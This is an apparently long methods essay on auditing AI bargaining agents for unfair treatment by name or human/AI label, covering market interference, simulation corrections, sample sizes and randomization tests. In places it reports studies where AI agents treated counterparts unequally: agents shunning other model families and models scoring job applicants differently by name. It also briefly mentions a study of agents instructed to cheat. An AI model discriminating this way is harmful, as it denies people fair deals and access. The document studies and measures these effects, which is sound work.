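A sandbox with one buyer leaves out competition between buyers. Suppose several seller agents have 50 laptops between them and 100 buyers each want one. Half the buyers are named Greg and half Jamal. When the sellers cannot see names, 25 buyers of each name get a laptop, but when the sellers can see names, 30 Gregs and 20 Jamals get one.

| Comparison | Difference in the chance of getting a laptop |
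|---|---|
| Jamal and Greg in the market with visible names | 20 percentage points lower for Jamal |
| Jamal with visible names and Jamal with hidden names | 10 points lower with visible names |
| A market of only Jamals and a market of only Gregs | None |

Jamal is 20 points less likely than Greg to get a laptop, but hiding the names would raise his chance by only 10 points. Greg would lose the other 10, which he had gained at Jamal's expense. Comparing a market of only Jamals with a market of only Gregs would not reveal this gap, because the sellers have 50 laptops to sell in either case.

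This also affects ordinary swaps. Suppose the auditor renames some of the Gregs and uses the others as a comparison group. If the renamed buyers then buy fewer laptops, some of those laptops go to the comparison group and improve its results. Researchers call this *interference*, which means that one participant's treatment changes other participants' outcomes. Interference can also work through prices. *Cluster Randomized Designs for One-Sided Bipartite Experiments* (2022) gives the example of a buyer who becomes willing to pay more for a scarce good and so raises its price for everyone else.

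The resulting error can be large. In *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments*, Holtz (2020) compared an Airbnb experiment that randomized individual listings with one that randomized clusters of similar listings. He estimated that interference accounted for 32.6% of the effect found by randomizing individual listings. *Interference, Bias, and Variance in Two-Sided Marketplace Experimentation* (2021) cites earlier studies in which the bias was as large as the effect. All this evidence comes from tests of platform changes, and nobody knows the equivalent figure for identity swaps among AI agents.

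Johari and Murthy (2026) prove in *One-Sided Randomization in Two-Sided Platform Experiments* that, in a simplified booking market with many more participants on one side, an experiment on the scarcer side largely avoids interference under fairly mild conditions. An auditor who varies buyers' identities could therefore reduce interference by stocking the sandbox with far more laptops than buyers, so that one buyer's purchase rarely deprives another.

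Sellers in Johari and Murthy's model accept every booking, so the model leaves out the selective refusal that an identity audit tests for. A seller agent with one laptop and five interested buyers can ignore a buyer named Jamal and still make the sale, while one with unsold stock has a reason to answer him. An audit that covers only markets with plentiful supply could therefore miss the worst treatment.

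### Running copies of a whole market

To study a market with scarce goods, the auditor can vary the condition of the entire market. The auditor saves a simulated market at a chosen moment and runs three copies of it. Names are hidden in the first copy, visible in the second, and swapped in the third, so that every Greg becomes a Jamal and every Jamal a Greg. Swapping keeps the mix of names the same and lets each buyer trade under both names. If running all three conditions from every saved market is too expensive, the auditor randomly assigns conditions to the markets.

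As with a series of sales, each copy of a market counts as one observation, however many buyers it contains. Splitting a large market into many small ones gives more observations but leaves each buyer fewer sellers to choose from, which may change how buyers are treated.

Wang and colleagues studied unsafe behavior by running three markets of 100 agents for 30 simulated days and then copying them. In each copy, one of five models took over the same 20 agents for another week, under ordinary instructions, deadline pressure or instructions to cheat. They ran each of the 45 combinations of market, model and condition only once, so it is hard to separate the effect of a condition from luck. Their confidence intervals come from resampling the tested agents. Agents in one market are not independent, so these intervals probably make the results look more certain than they are.

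Liu and colleagues ran the market experiment closest to an identity audit, using 25 agents from five model families. In one condition, each agent learned which family its counterparts belonged to. Over ten runs of 24 rounds, this knowledge sharply reduced trade between families and had the largest effect of any change they tested. It didn't improve quality or wealth.

The harm was mainly lost access to work, because agents stopped hiring contractors from other model families. But the labels were true, so an agent might have chosen its own family because it could better predict the quality of the work. Running more copies with the labels shuffled among the agents would help separate reactions to the label from reactions to real differences between the models.

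### Project Deal

The office market that Anthropic ran in December 2025 was one of four parallel markets, all using the same instructions from employees. In two of them, every agent ran on Opus 4.5. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of being represented by the weaker Haiku 4.5. Participants did not know about this difference, or which market would decide the real trades, until they had completed a survey.

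| Outcome | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | Significant at 5%? |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | Yes |
| Chance that a listed item sells | 6.6 points higher | No |
| Price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher | Yes |
| Price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower | Yes |

The price differences are about a fifth of the $12 median price. In one case, a seller's broken bicycle sold to the same buyer for $38 when Haiku was the seller's agent and for $65 when Opus was. Anthropic cautions that the agents chose which deals to make, so the estimates may be too high if Opus also found better opportunities.

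Participants gave little sign of noticing the disadvantage. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked Opus's results higher and 11 ranked Haiku's higher. With so few people, the true share who would prefer Opus's results could be from about 42% to 76%, so the survey doesn't prove that the disadvantage was invisible. But these participants saw the outcomes of all four markets side by side. Jamal would see only his own, so he would be even less likely to notice.

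Project Deal changed how well each person's representative could bargain, not who the representative appeared to be, so it was not an identity-swap audit.

The design would still work well for testing the effects of identity. All the agents would run on the same model. Two markets would show neutral account numbers, and two would show names, swapped between those two markets so that each person's agent trades once as Greg and once as Jamal. The same bicycle would then be on sale under both names, and the neutral markets would provide a baseline for measuring how much of any gap is Jamal's loss and how much is Greg's gain. As with a simulated buyer, a program would have to hide each agent's displayed name from the agent itself.

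Four markets would be too few for a firm result, though. Anthropic's calculations account for the relation between one person's deals, but not for the effect that people in the same market have on each other. Simulation makes it practical to run more markets.

### Magentic Marketplace as a test environment

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua et al., 2025) presents an open-source simulation, developed mainly at Microsoft, that could host an identity-swap audit. Assistant agents shop for customers, and service agents represent restaurants or home-improvement contractors. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses. Agents can search, send and receive messages, propose orders and pay, all through a central server where an auditor could log these actions. The agents run outside the server, so the auditor would have to save their private notes separately.

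An auditor can replace some of the agents with rule-based ones and add new actions without rebuilding the system. To test whether a business treats customers differently, the auditor would have scripted customers contact its service agents under different names. To test whether customers' assistants treat businesses differently, the auditor would vary the business owners' names and record which businesses the assistants contact. Most of the models that Bansal and colleagues tested contacted only a few businesses, however many they found, so much of any unequal treatment could occur before the first message.

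The assistants also chose the first proposal they received in 60% to 100% of cases and almost never chose the third, which could hide an identity effect. Microsoft's blog post *Magentic Marketplace* reports a first-proposal rate of 93.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 100% for GPT-4o. An assistant that always accepts the first proposal will look fair if the auditor randomizes the order of arrival. The auditor could run one version in which the server holds all proposals and delivers them together, and a second with normal timing. Slow replies also matter, because if a business answers Jamal's assistant last, the assistant has probably already bought from someone else, even if the late offer was better.

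Other features need changing too. The restaurants have menus, prices and amenities but no stock levels, which an auditor would have to add to make customers compete for scarce goods. The published experiments used static markets in which agents did not learn from earlier deals. The restaurants also list their prices, so an auditor would need to give both sides reservation prices and a reason to haggle.

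*BazaarBench* suits the laptop sale better because its agents resell single items, remember past dealings and can ignore each other. Magentic Marketplace is better for auditing a company's sales agent or a shopping assistant that chooses among many sellers. Neither experiment swapped demographic identities, so the auditor would have to add the names and check that they appear only where intended.

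## Using human counterparts

In every audit so far, the buyer could be a script, a formula or a language model. But agents such as Muse also bargain with people. Asking whether an agent treats people fairly can mean asking how it treats a real person, who makes typing mistakes, gets annoyed and may walk away, or how it treats a counterpart that its instructions describe as human, whoever is actually writing. The experiment in which AI agents stopped favoring their own group once the researchers described the other group as human tested only the effect of that description.

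### Separating the person from the label

The auditor can separate these by varying who the buyer really is and, independently, whether the agent's instructions call the buyer a human or an AI. The buyers don't know which label the agent sees. Average laptop prices might then look like this:

| Actual buyer | Labeled human | Labeled AI |
|---|---|---|
| Person | $770 | $785 |
| Language model | $800 | $810 |

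Changing the label from human to AI adds $15 to the price when the buyer is a person and $10 when it is a model. Both figures are total effects, since the buyers can react.

When both are labelled as human, people pay $30 less than the model. This gap comes from differences in how people and this particular model bargain, and from the agent's responses to those differences. It does not show that the agent is kinder to real people. The agent receives only text, so a person can influence it only through what they write, what they bid and how quickly they answer. If a person and a model sent the same messages at the same times, the agent could not treat them differently except by chance.

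In real marketplaces with honest labels, every person is labeled human and every model is labeled AI. The gap between those two groups is $40, and sales records alone cannot show how much of it comes from the label.

The design also depends on the agent believing the labels, so the auditor should run a belief check in all four conditions. A model labeled human has to write like a human. *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026) describes a way to achieve this in a game where partners describe pictures to each other. The researchers adjusted a model's prompt in simulated games until its descriptions resembled people's in style and grew shorter at a similar rate. They then tested whether human partners could tell that it was an AI. A negotiation audit would need to test whether the audited agent could tell.

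The wording of the label matters too. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), which tested whether models give in to a wrong majority, told models that some participants were "AI assistants like you" and others were human. "Like you" suggests kinship as well as stating a fact, so an auditor should leave it out or test it separately. The study also included a baseline without labels, which a negotiation audit needs for the same reason that a name swap needs an unnamed buyer.

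### How people treat an AI

People react to the agent's offers, and they may also bargain differently because they know it is an AI. Fu, Hanaki and Wang (*Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, 2026) measured this with 78 people, two thirds of them undergraduates, at the University of Osaka in March 2026. Each participant played ten rounds of a bargaining game over 100 points.

In each round, the first player proposed a split. If the second player refused, they made a counteroffer, and if that failed, the first player made a final offer. Refusing the final offer left both with nothing. At each new stage, points lost 40% of their value for the first player and 60% for the second. The roles changed at random between rounds.

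Each of the three treatments had 26 participants. In one, people bargained with each other. In another, they knowingly bargained with OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The third also used GPT-5.4, but the AI's earnings could go to a person. Each participant in this treatment had a 50% chance of receiving, instead of their own earnings, what an AI agent in the same role had earned against someone else.

| Result | Person against person | Person against AI | Person against AI with human beneficiary |
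|---|---|---|---|
| People's average opening offer | 41.7 | 38.2 | 38.3 |
| Equal splits among people's 130 opening offers | 27 | 9 | 11 |
| Share of opening offers below 50 that people accepted | 85.3% | 86.0% | 97.6% |
| Rounds without a deal | 8.5% | 1.9% | 0% |

People offered the AI about 3.5 points less than they offered each other. They were about equally willing to accept uneven offers from the AI and from people, although in the last five rounds they accepted fewer from people. A human beneficiary did not make people more generous on average, but it made them more willing to accept the AI's uneven offers.

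The beneficiary effect is less certain than it looks, because the same 26 people made all the decisions in that treatment. A simple test gives a p-value below 0.001, but in a regression that allows for repeated decisions by the same person, the effect is significant only at the 5% level. Lower stakes probably don't explain the effect. The payment rule halved the chance that a participant's own result would count, so refusing a bad offer should have cost them less money on average.

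All of these results are about people's behavior. In both AI treatments, GPT-5.4 was correctly told that it was playing with "a human user". The experiment therefore covers only one of the four conditions in the laptop table, a person labeled human, and cannot show whether GPT-5.4 treats humans and AIs differently.

It does show how easily an auditor could blame or credit the agent for what people do. On the laptop's $400 surplus, 3.5 points would be $14. If people open $14 lower because the seller is an AI, they may pay less than simulated buyers even when the agent follows the same rule with everyone. Similarly, people who moved first in Osaka earned 56.3 points against GPT-5.4 and 51.4 against other people. Some of that difference could come from GPT-5.4 accepting offers more readily, and some from people offering it less.

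The auditor can avoid this problem by comparing human buyers with other human buyers. All the buyers know that the seller is an AI, and only the name or label shown to the agent differs. Their attitudes to AI are then the same on average in both conditions, so these attitudes cannot create a gap by themselves, although they may widen or narrow an existing one.

The auditor can also test the agent's responses to fixed offers without recruiting anyone. Fu and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 every possible opening offer from 0 to 100 points, 100 times each. It accepted 24 points in 30% of trials, 30 points in 62% and 38 points in 98%. Repeating this with "another AI agent" in place of "a human user" would measure the effect of the label at each offer. The researchers also asked GPT-5.4 to explain each response, but an auditor should leave out that request because it can change the answer. GPT-5.4 opened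 with exactly 40 points in 253 of 260 rounds of the main experiment, but in only 194 of 260 trials that asked it to explain its offer.

### Similar totals, different bargaining

If simulated buyers behaved like people, an audit would need few human participants. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* found that comparing average results can make simulated buyers and people look more alike than they are. The paper appeared in March 2026 but used May 2024 versions of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

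The researchers recruited 216 people in the United States and put them in groups of three to trade colored chips. Each player started with ten chips of each color. Green chips were worth $0.50 to everyone, but each player had a private, random value between $0.10 and $1.00 for every other color. A player who valued blue chips at $0.20 could therefore gain by selling them to someone who valued them at $0.90. Each player proposed three trades, and the others could accept or decline.

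The researchers then gave the same starting positions to groups of language models and to groups of Bayesian agents. A Bayesian agent is a program that starts with probabilities for what the other players' chips are worth to them, updates these after every acceptance or refusal, and proposes the trade with the highest expected gain.

In the three-color version, people achieved 59% of the maximum total gain and GPT-4o achieved 62%. Across all versions, the Bayesian agents reached 74% to 80%, while Gemini reached only 42% to 45%. On this measure, GPT-4o looks like a good substitute for people.

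The groups traded quite differently, however. People usually offered about as many chips as they asked for and proposed trades that would benefit them. The language models often offered more chips than they requested, sometimes five for one, and more of their proposals would have lost them money. Other language models accepted most of these offers. The Bayesian agents asked for more than they gave, and the others often refused.

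No group mixed people with AI agents, so the experiment doesn't show how GPT-4o would have treated a person. For an auditor, it mainly shows that comparing a simulated buyer's average gain with people's is not enough. The auditor should also compare the size of its concessions, how often it refuses and what it does after a bad offer.

A simulated buyer that doesn't bargain like a person can also hide a bias entirely. In *LLM Rationalis?*, people settled about halfway between the two sides' limits, while GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini settled near the seller's minimum whichever side they played. If every simulated laptop sale ended at the owner's $600 minimum, Greg and Jamal would pay the same price, even if the agent would have held out longer against a human buyer named Jamal.

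### Running sessions with people

The best model for an audit with human buyers is the experiment in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026), in which people judged each other. Groups of three divided 12 points over ten rounds, and any two players could agree on a split and leave the third with nothing. Every player was human, but each saw the others labeled "Human" or "AI" and did not know their own label.

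In groups with both labels, players shown as AI earned about 18% less per round than those shown as human (£0.73 against £0.88). Other players left them out of agreements slightly more often, but most of the gap came from their smaller shares in the agreements they joined. Describing the AI as acting for a person made little difference to the gap, though the result was too imprecise to rule out a small effect. In Osaka, a human beneficiary also did not raise people's offers.

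Since the labels were random and hidden from the people who carried them, the 18% could not come from any difference in how those people chose to bargain at the start. An auditor of an AI agent can use the same arrangement:

1. Each participant bargains as themselves, with an assigned price limit for the laptop.
2. A program randomly picks the name or label that the agent sees, and hides it from the participant.
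3. The program filters messages in both directions, as it does with a buyer model, and also keeps the participant's real name from the agent.
4. The agent starts each session without memory of earlier ones.

A participant can bargain several times under different names, which removes some of the variation between people. The auditor then needs to balance the order of the names, because people learn from earlier rounds. In Osaka, opening offers fell by almost one point per round.

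Auditors can instead train people to follow a script, as in the car-dealership audits. If the agent communicates only in writing, a program can follow the script more reliably and for less money. Human testers are more useful when the agent bargains over the phone, where accent and tone may signal identity. The auditor can't easily give one person's voice to another, so should use several speakers for each accent.

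Participants need a reason to bargain seriously. Godazgar and colleagues paid about £6 an hour plus a bonus of up to £3.06, based on one randomly chosen round. Participants didn't know which round would count, so they had the same reason to try in all of them. A laptop audit could pay buyers a bonus of 2% of their gain, so someone who bought at $780 would earn $4.40 and someone who bought at $811 would earn $3.78.

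That 62-cent difference means participants would lose money because of the agent's discrimination. The auditor can make up the loss after the study but should not announce this beforehand, since doing so would weaken the incentive to bargain. No participant should risk their own money. In the chip-trading study, nobody's bonus could fall below zero. The laptop program can block any purchase above the buyer's limit and record the attempt, so the auditor still learns whether the agent pressured someone into a bad deal.

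Participants labelled as AIs may need the most protection, because an agent that is careful with humans might be ruder or more deceptive towards what it takes to be a machine. The auditor should screen messages for abuse, give the agent no personal data or means of payment, and let participants leave at any time with their basic pay.

Godazgar and colleagues had to deceive their participants about who was an AI. They had approval from an ethics board and told everyone the truth afterwards. About 9% of participants had doubted that the supposed AIs were real. An agent audit can be more honest because only the agent has to receive false information. The consent form can state that the buyer will bargain with an AI system and that the system may see a name or description other than the buyer's own. Afterwards, the auditor should tell participants which name the agent saw and why, and let them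 withdraw their data.

Dropouts can distort the result. Of the 3,249 people who joined a group in Godazgar and colleagues' experiment, 2,234 remained in the analysis. The paper reports dropouts only for all labels combined, so readers can't tell whether more of the people shown as AI left after getting poor offers. In the laptop audit, the auditor should report dropouts for each name and count a buyer who leaves during bargaining as a failed sale.

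### Correcting a simulation with a small human sample

The chip-trading study paid participants $12.24 on average for half an hour. At that rate, 2,000 participants would cost about $24,500, so most audits will have far more simulated negotiations than human ones.

*Personality Engineering with AI Agents* (Vaccaro and Curhan, 2026) proposes running large numbers of negotiations between AI agents, whose warmth and dominance researchers can set precisely, and using smaller samples of people to find and correct differences between the AI and human results. Vaccaro and Curhan regard the AI negotiations as informative about people but not interchangeable with human data. Their paper contains no new experiment. For the statistics, they cite *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026).

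Hullman and colleagues explain why a simulation that is accurate on average can still get a gap wrong. Suppose simulated buyers pay $5 more than people would when the agent sees Jamal's name and $5 less when it sees Greg's. The average error is zero, but the simulation overstates the gap by $10. Hiding the name from the buyer model doesn't prevent this error. If the agent is tougher on Jamal and the model gives in where a person would push back, the error will be larger under Jamal's name.

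The correction requires some scenarios that both people and simulated buyers have gone through. One version of it is

corrected gap = human gap − λ × (simulated gap in the same scenarios − simulated gap in the large sample)

where λ, usually between 0 and 1, is how much weight the auditor gives the simulation. For example, suppose the auditor randomly picks 200 laptop scenarios and has one person bargain as Greg and another as Jamal in each. The human gap is $22. Simulated buyers show a gap of $28 in those 200 scenarios and $31 in 5,000 others. The 200 scenarios therefore seem to produce slightly smaller gaps than usual, and the human figure should go up a little. With λ at 1, the corrected gap is $25. With λ at 0, the auditor ignores the simulation and reports $22.

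The best λ depends on how well the simulation predicts which scenarios produce large gaps among people. If the simulated and human gaps vary equally from scenario to scenario and have a correlation of ρ, the best λ is about ρ. With a very large simulated sample, the human scenarios then become as informative as

effective number of scenarios = actual number / (1 − ρ²)

At a correlation of 0.8, the 200 scenarios would give an estimate as precise as about 556 scenarios with human data alone, compared with only 228 at a correlation of 0.35. At the lower correlation, the corrected gap would be $23, and setting λ to 1 would make the estimate less precise than the human data alone.

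Results so far are closer to the lower figure. In a study described by Hullman and colleagues, adding 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones was worth at most 1,275 extra human decisions, or about 13%. Another project, on two social surveys, found a gain of at most 14%. Neither involved bargaining, so an auditor should estimate the correlation in a pilot before paying for a large simulation.

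The method can correct for a biased simulation if several conditions hold. The auditor must choose the scenarios given to people at random from the same pool as the rest, or reweight them to match. The buyer model must not have been trained or adjusted on the human results. The audited agent must be the same version with the same instructions throughout. The human sample must be large enough for a stable correction. It must also resemble the buyers the audit is about, because a correction based on Osaka undergraduates, for example, would adjust the results towards those students' behavior.

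Hullman and colleagues point out that researchers with enough human data for a reliable correction may be satisfied with that data alone. An auditor may then get more from using the simulation to choose what to test. It could cheaply compare 50 names, then select the five with the largest gaps for sessions with people. Some of those gaps will probably disappear in the human sessions. In a comparison with 156 published experiments, some models produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people. The models also reproduced people's results less often in studies on sensitive topics such as race and gender.

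## Measures, sample sizes and tests

A laptop audit with simulated or human buyers can produce thousands of prices and transcripts. The auditor has to summarize them in a few measures, and which buyer appears worse off can depend on the measures the auditor chooses.

### What to measure

| Outcome | What to record | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer's gain | Price limit minus price, or zero without a deal | Combines price and access in one number |
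| Deal rate | Share of episodes that end in a sale, and who ended the others | Often close to 100% |
| Number of turns | Messages until the deal or breakdown | An early breakdown also makes the talks short |
| Concession path | The agent's first price and each later price | Ends when the talks end |
| Tone and explanation | Ratings of the agent's messages | A polite seller can still charge more |

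The buyer's gain, or the buyer's share of the surplus if the goods differ, should usually be the main outcome, because it covers both the price and the risk of getting no laptop.

The deal rate alone can miss differences in how well agents negotiate. Frontier models in TERMS-Bench closed nearly every possible deal but differed widely in how much of the surplus they won. A very agreeable buyer also hides differences between test conditions. In *Cross-Lingual Persona Effects in LLM Negotiation*, cooperative buyers reached a deal in 98.6% of negotiations in both English and Korean, while buyers without a set personality did so in 25.0% in English and 73.6% in Korean. The auditor should also record who walked away. When buyers without a set personality faced a seller in no hurry, 32 of 36 English negotiations failed, and the buyer ended 28 of them.

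The number of turns matters because delay can reduce the surplus. The supply-contract negotiators in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* took about three rounds, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical solution, and under the game's discounting this delay lost them 21% to 34% of the best possible surplus.

The concession path helps explain a gap in the other outcomes. In the English–Korean experiment, the buyers' opening offers were almost identical, but Korean-speaking sellers conceded more, by about 35% of the distance between the two sides' target prices. An average concession rate may not show when concessions occur. People in *LLM Rationalis?* conceded in sharp bursts and otherwise held firm, so the auditor should keep every offer.

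### Why the prices of completed deals mislead

Suppose Greg and Jamal each try to buy a laptop 100 times, with a limit of $1,000.

| Buyer | Deals | Average price | Gain per deal | Gain per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greg | 90 of 100 | $780 | $220 | $198 |
| Jamal | 60 of 100 | $770 | $230 | $138 |

Jamal is $60 worse off than Greg per attempt, but an auditor who looks only at completed sales will conclude that the agent favors him by $10. His average price may be lower only because his expensive negotiations failed and so produced no price to count. The owner also loses, earning $102 per attempt from Jamal and $162 from Greg, so this treatment would be hard to defend as good business.

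Counting a breakdown as zero gain is right only if the buyer's limit reflects his alternatives. If another shop sells the same laptop for $800, neither buyer should pay this agent more than that. Greg's average gain per attempt is then 0.9 × $20 = $18 and Jamal's is 0.6 × $30 = $18, so Jamal loses nothing overall compared with Greg. In an experiment, the auditor sets the limit and should state the assumptions about other sellers behind it.

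Prices in the English–Korean experiment averaged 51% of the way from the buyer's target to the seller's in English and 26% in Korean. The researchers did not conclude that Korean gets buyers better prices, because the language also changed which negotiations succeeded. Comparing prices only in scenarios where both buyers got a deal doesn't solve this problem, because those are the easy scenarios. Only two of the 12 scenarios produced a deal in every combination of conditions.

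### Rating tone and explanations

*Interactional Fairness in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Binkyte, 2025) adapts rating questions from workplace research. Some cover respect, such as whether the other side was polite and considered one's views, and others cover explanations, such as whether the reasons were clear, honest and sufficient. Answers range from 1 to 5.

Binkyte tried these ratings on AI agents dividing ten tokens. One agent proposed a split, respectfully or dismissively and with or without a good reason, and the other rated the message and accepted or refused. The experiment had 24 conditions with five runs each. Some agents refused an equal split because of its dismissive tone, and they accepted a 6–4 split mainly when the proposer was respectful and gave a reason. But the agents had been instructed to assess tone and explanation, which may partly explain the refusals. Each run also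 consisted of a single offer with no haggling.

An auditor can use the questions without relying on those results. The rater should not see the buyer's name. In *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*, Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had 18 language models assess 3,000 call-center transcripts. When the researchers changed details such as the worker's name, speaking style or past scores, between 5.4% and 13.0% of the yes-or-no judgments reversed. Some of those reversals may be ordinary variation between runs, but a rater influenced by the buyer's name could report a false difference in the laptop agent's tone or miss a real one.

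The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government evaluators, recommends checking automated scores against human judgments on a representative sample (*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, 2026). For the laptop audit, that sample should include failed negotiations as well as sales.

### How many episodes

The number of episodes depends on how much prices vary, how small a gap the auditor wants to find, and how often the audit may miss it. With a 5% significance test and 80% power, meaning that the audit detects a real gap of the chosen size four times out of five,

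episodes per name = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / gap²

where σ is the standard deviation of the price. If σ is $60 and the gap is $15, the audit needs about 251 episodes per name, or 502 in all.

If the auditor runs each scenario under both names, and the two prices have a correlation of ρ, then

matched pairs = 2 × (1 − ρ) × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / gap²

A correlation of 0.5 reduces the number of pairs needed to 126, or 252 episodes. Using the same random draws in both runs of a pair can raise the correlation and reduce that number further.

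| Gap to detect | Separate episodes per name | Matched pairs at a correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $31 | 59 | 30 |
| $15 | 251 | 126 |
| $12 | 392 | 196 |
| $5 | 2,260 | 1,130 |

The $60 standard deviation applies to prices when every negotiation succeeds. If a tenth fail and count as zero, the standard deviation of the buyer's gain rises to about $87, and detecting a $15 difference takes about 530 separate episodes per name. A large difference in deal rates is easier to detect. Detecting the $60 loss per attempt in Jamal's case would take only about 50 episodes per name.

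The auditor must also choose between more scenarios and more repeats. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) separates the variation between tasks from the variation between runs of the same task. Repeats reduce only the second kind. If the agent overcharges Jamal for laptops but not for bicycles, running the same three laptop listings 100 times will not reveal the difference.

In its report AI 800-3, NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes between performance on a benchmark's questions and performance on the wider set of similar questions. A result that is precise for 12 listings may be imprecise for used-laptop sales in general. New scenarios are therefore usually a better use of money than extra repeats, but the auditor needs at least two runs of each scenario under the same name to measure chance variation.

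### The noise floor

The *noise floor* is how much outcomes differ between repeated runs with the same identity cue. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured run-to-run variation in coding agents by running 500 programming tasks ten times in each of 12 setups, 60,000 runs in all. Depending on the setup, the share of tasks solved was 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points higher in the best run than in the worst.

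Runs still varied when the models' temperature, which controls how randomly they choose words, was set to zero. They often diverged within the first few percent of their text and ended up with different strategies. Something similar could easily happen in a sale, where one changed word in the agent's first message can draw a different reply.

An auditor can estimate the noise floor by collecting two sets of 251 sales under Greg's name and calculating the gap between their averages. With a standard deviation of $60, that gap will fall within about $10.50 of zero 95% of the time. If it is often larger, something differs between the sets, such as the date or server load.

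### What counts as one observation

The agent gives eight prices in an eight-round sale, but they are not independent evidence. Each price starts from the last one, so a bad first round makes all the later ones look bad too.

Schessl (2026), in *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*, estimates the loss of information with a formula from climate science:

effective observations = n × (1 − r) / (1 + r)

where r is the correlation between one turn's value and the next. With 200 turns and a correlation of 0.8, only about 22 observations remain. In Schessl's worked example, this changes a p-value of 0.034 into 0.51.

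The laptop audit's 251 sales, with eight rounds each, give 2,008 prices. At a correlation of 0.8, the formula yields 223 observations, fewer than the number of sales. Schessl sets the number of conversations as the minimum, so the audit has 251 observations, the same as if it had recorded one number per sale.

After Schessl applied corrections of this kind to 202 conversations between people and chatbots, 34 of 81 apparently significant results (42%) were no longer significant. That share may differ elsewhere, and because only five people took part, even the conversations were not fully independent. Correlation between turns is still a general problem. It was strongest for running totals, which had an average correlation of 0.93 from one turn to the next, while some measures of change from turn to turn had almost none.

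The safest approach is to calculate one outcome per episode before running any tests. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly averages about two billion data points by entity before testing. If memory carries over between episodes, the unit of analysis is the whole series, and if buyers compete in a shared market, it is the market. An auditor who wants to study individual rounds can resample whole conversations, which keeps related turns together.

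### AgentFairBench

AgentFairBench is the most careful statistical work on identity swaps for AI agents, although it contains no bargaining. Morla and colleagues wrote 48 short profiles, 24 of job applicants and 12 each of loan applicants and patients, with no age, pronoun or other demographic detail. They presented each profile under six kinds of name, for White, Black and Hispanic men and women. The model made a yes-or-no decision and gave a score, from 0 to 100 for job applicants and from 1 to 5 for loan applicants and patients.

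The researchers also varied the instructions, telling the model to decide directly, reason first, simulate a debate between an advocate and a skeptic, or say whether it wanted more information. A fifth version added text about as long as the reasoning instruction but didn't ask for reasoning.

Every condition used a single model call, including the debate, in which one model wrote both sides in one reply. The benchmark therefore tests whether different instructions change a decision, but not how bias develops when another party responds.

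The 7,909 decisions came from Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Fable and from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, in June and August 2026. Morla and colleagues analyzed 34 combinations of model, field and instruction. After correction for multiple tests, scores differed consistently between groups in four combinations, all in hiring: two with Sonnet, one with Fable and one with Llama. In all four, White men's names received the lowest average score, between 1.4 and 2.7 points below the highest group. In one of the Sonnet combinations, the model advanced 50.0% of applicants with White men's names and 64.6% of those with Black women's names. Requests for more information did not differ significantly between groups.

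The evidence on direction is weaker than the consistency suggests. The researchers wrote half of the hiring profiles later, and White men's names came last in both halves when they pooled the instructions and models. They calculate a 2.8% probability of this happening by chance (one sixth times one sixth), but that assumes they had predicted which group would come last. The probability that the same group, whichever it is, comes last in both halves by chance is one in six.

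The sample was large enough to detect a large effect reliably, but not a moderate one. In hiring, the test would detect a shift of 0.8 noise standard deviations for one group 98% of the time, but a shift of 0.5 only 66% of the time. Three of the four models came from one company. No loan or patient result remained significant after correction. For a larger study, Morla and colleagues recommend 36 profiles with three runs each over 50 profiles with two, because the third run gives a better estimate of the noise.

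### Six groups and a two-run difference

An earlier draft of the AgentFairBench paper reported substantial disparity because of a statistical error. It compared the spread between the highest and lowest of six groups with the difference between two repeated runs. The resulting ratio of about 2.4 looked like a clear sign of bias.

The highest and lowest of six random numbers are usually further apart than two random numbers. Suppose the agent ignores names, and its laptop prices vary from run to run following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of $40. Two sales to Greg will differ by $45 on average. With one sale to each of six names, the highest and lowest prices will differ by $101 on average. The ratio is 2.534 / 1.128, or about 2.25, so nearly all of the 2.4 ratio was an artifact.

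| Number of groups | Expected spread relative to a two-run difference, without bias |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 1.82 |
| 6 | 2.25 |
| 10 | 2.73 |

Mayilvaghanan and colleagues' measure averaged the differences between pairs. AgentFairBench kept the measure's name but took the full range across six groups, which helps to explain the mistake.

To correct for this, the auditor compares the six-group spread with a noise floor that is also based on six runs. The auditor draws six values from repeated runs under the same name, records their range and repeats this many times. Morla and colleagues did this separately for each profile, since some profiles produce noisier scores than others. Of 40 results, 32 exceeded the original floor and 10 exceeded the corrected one. Most of those 10 came from cases where Llama gave almost identical answers each time, which made the noise floor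 so small that the ratio of spread to floor meant little.

*PowerBench* (2026), which examines when language models refuse requests that would shift power, uses a similar correction. It compares the range of refusal rates across eight languages with the range that remains after shuffling the language labels.

### Shuffling the names

A *randomization test* checks whether the names matter without assuming that prices follow a particular distribution. For six names, it works as follows:

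1. The auditor runs every scenario under every name and averages any repeated runs.
2. The auditor calculates the average price for each name and the range of these six averages.
3. A program shuffles the names within each scenario, leaving the prices as they are, and calculates the range again.
4. The program repeats the shuffle 10,000 times.
5. The p-value is the number of shuffled ranges at least as large as the real one, plus one, divided by 10,001.

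If the agent ignores names, the result with the real labels should look like a typical result with shuffled labels. Shuffling within a scenario matters because prices differ between scenarios regardless of the name used, as they do for a house and a laptop.

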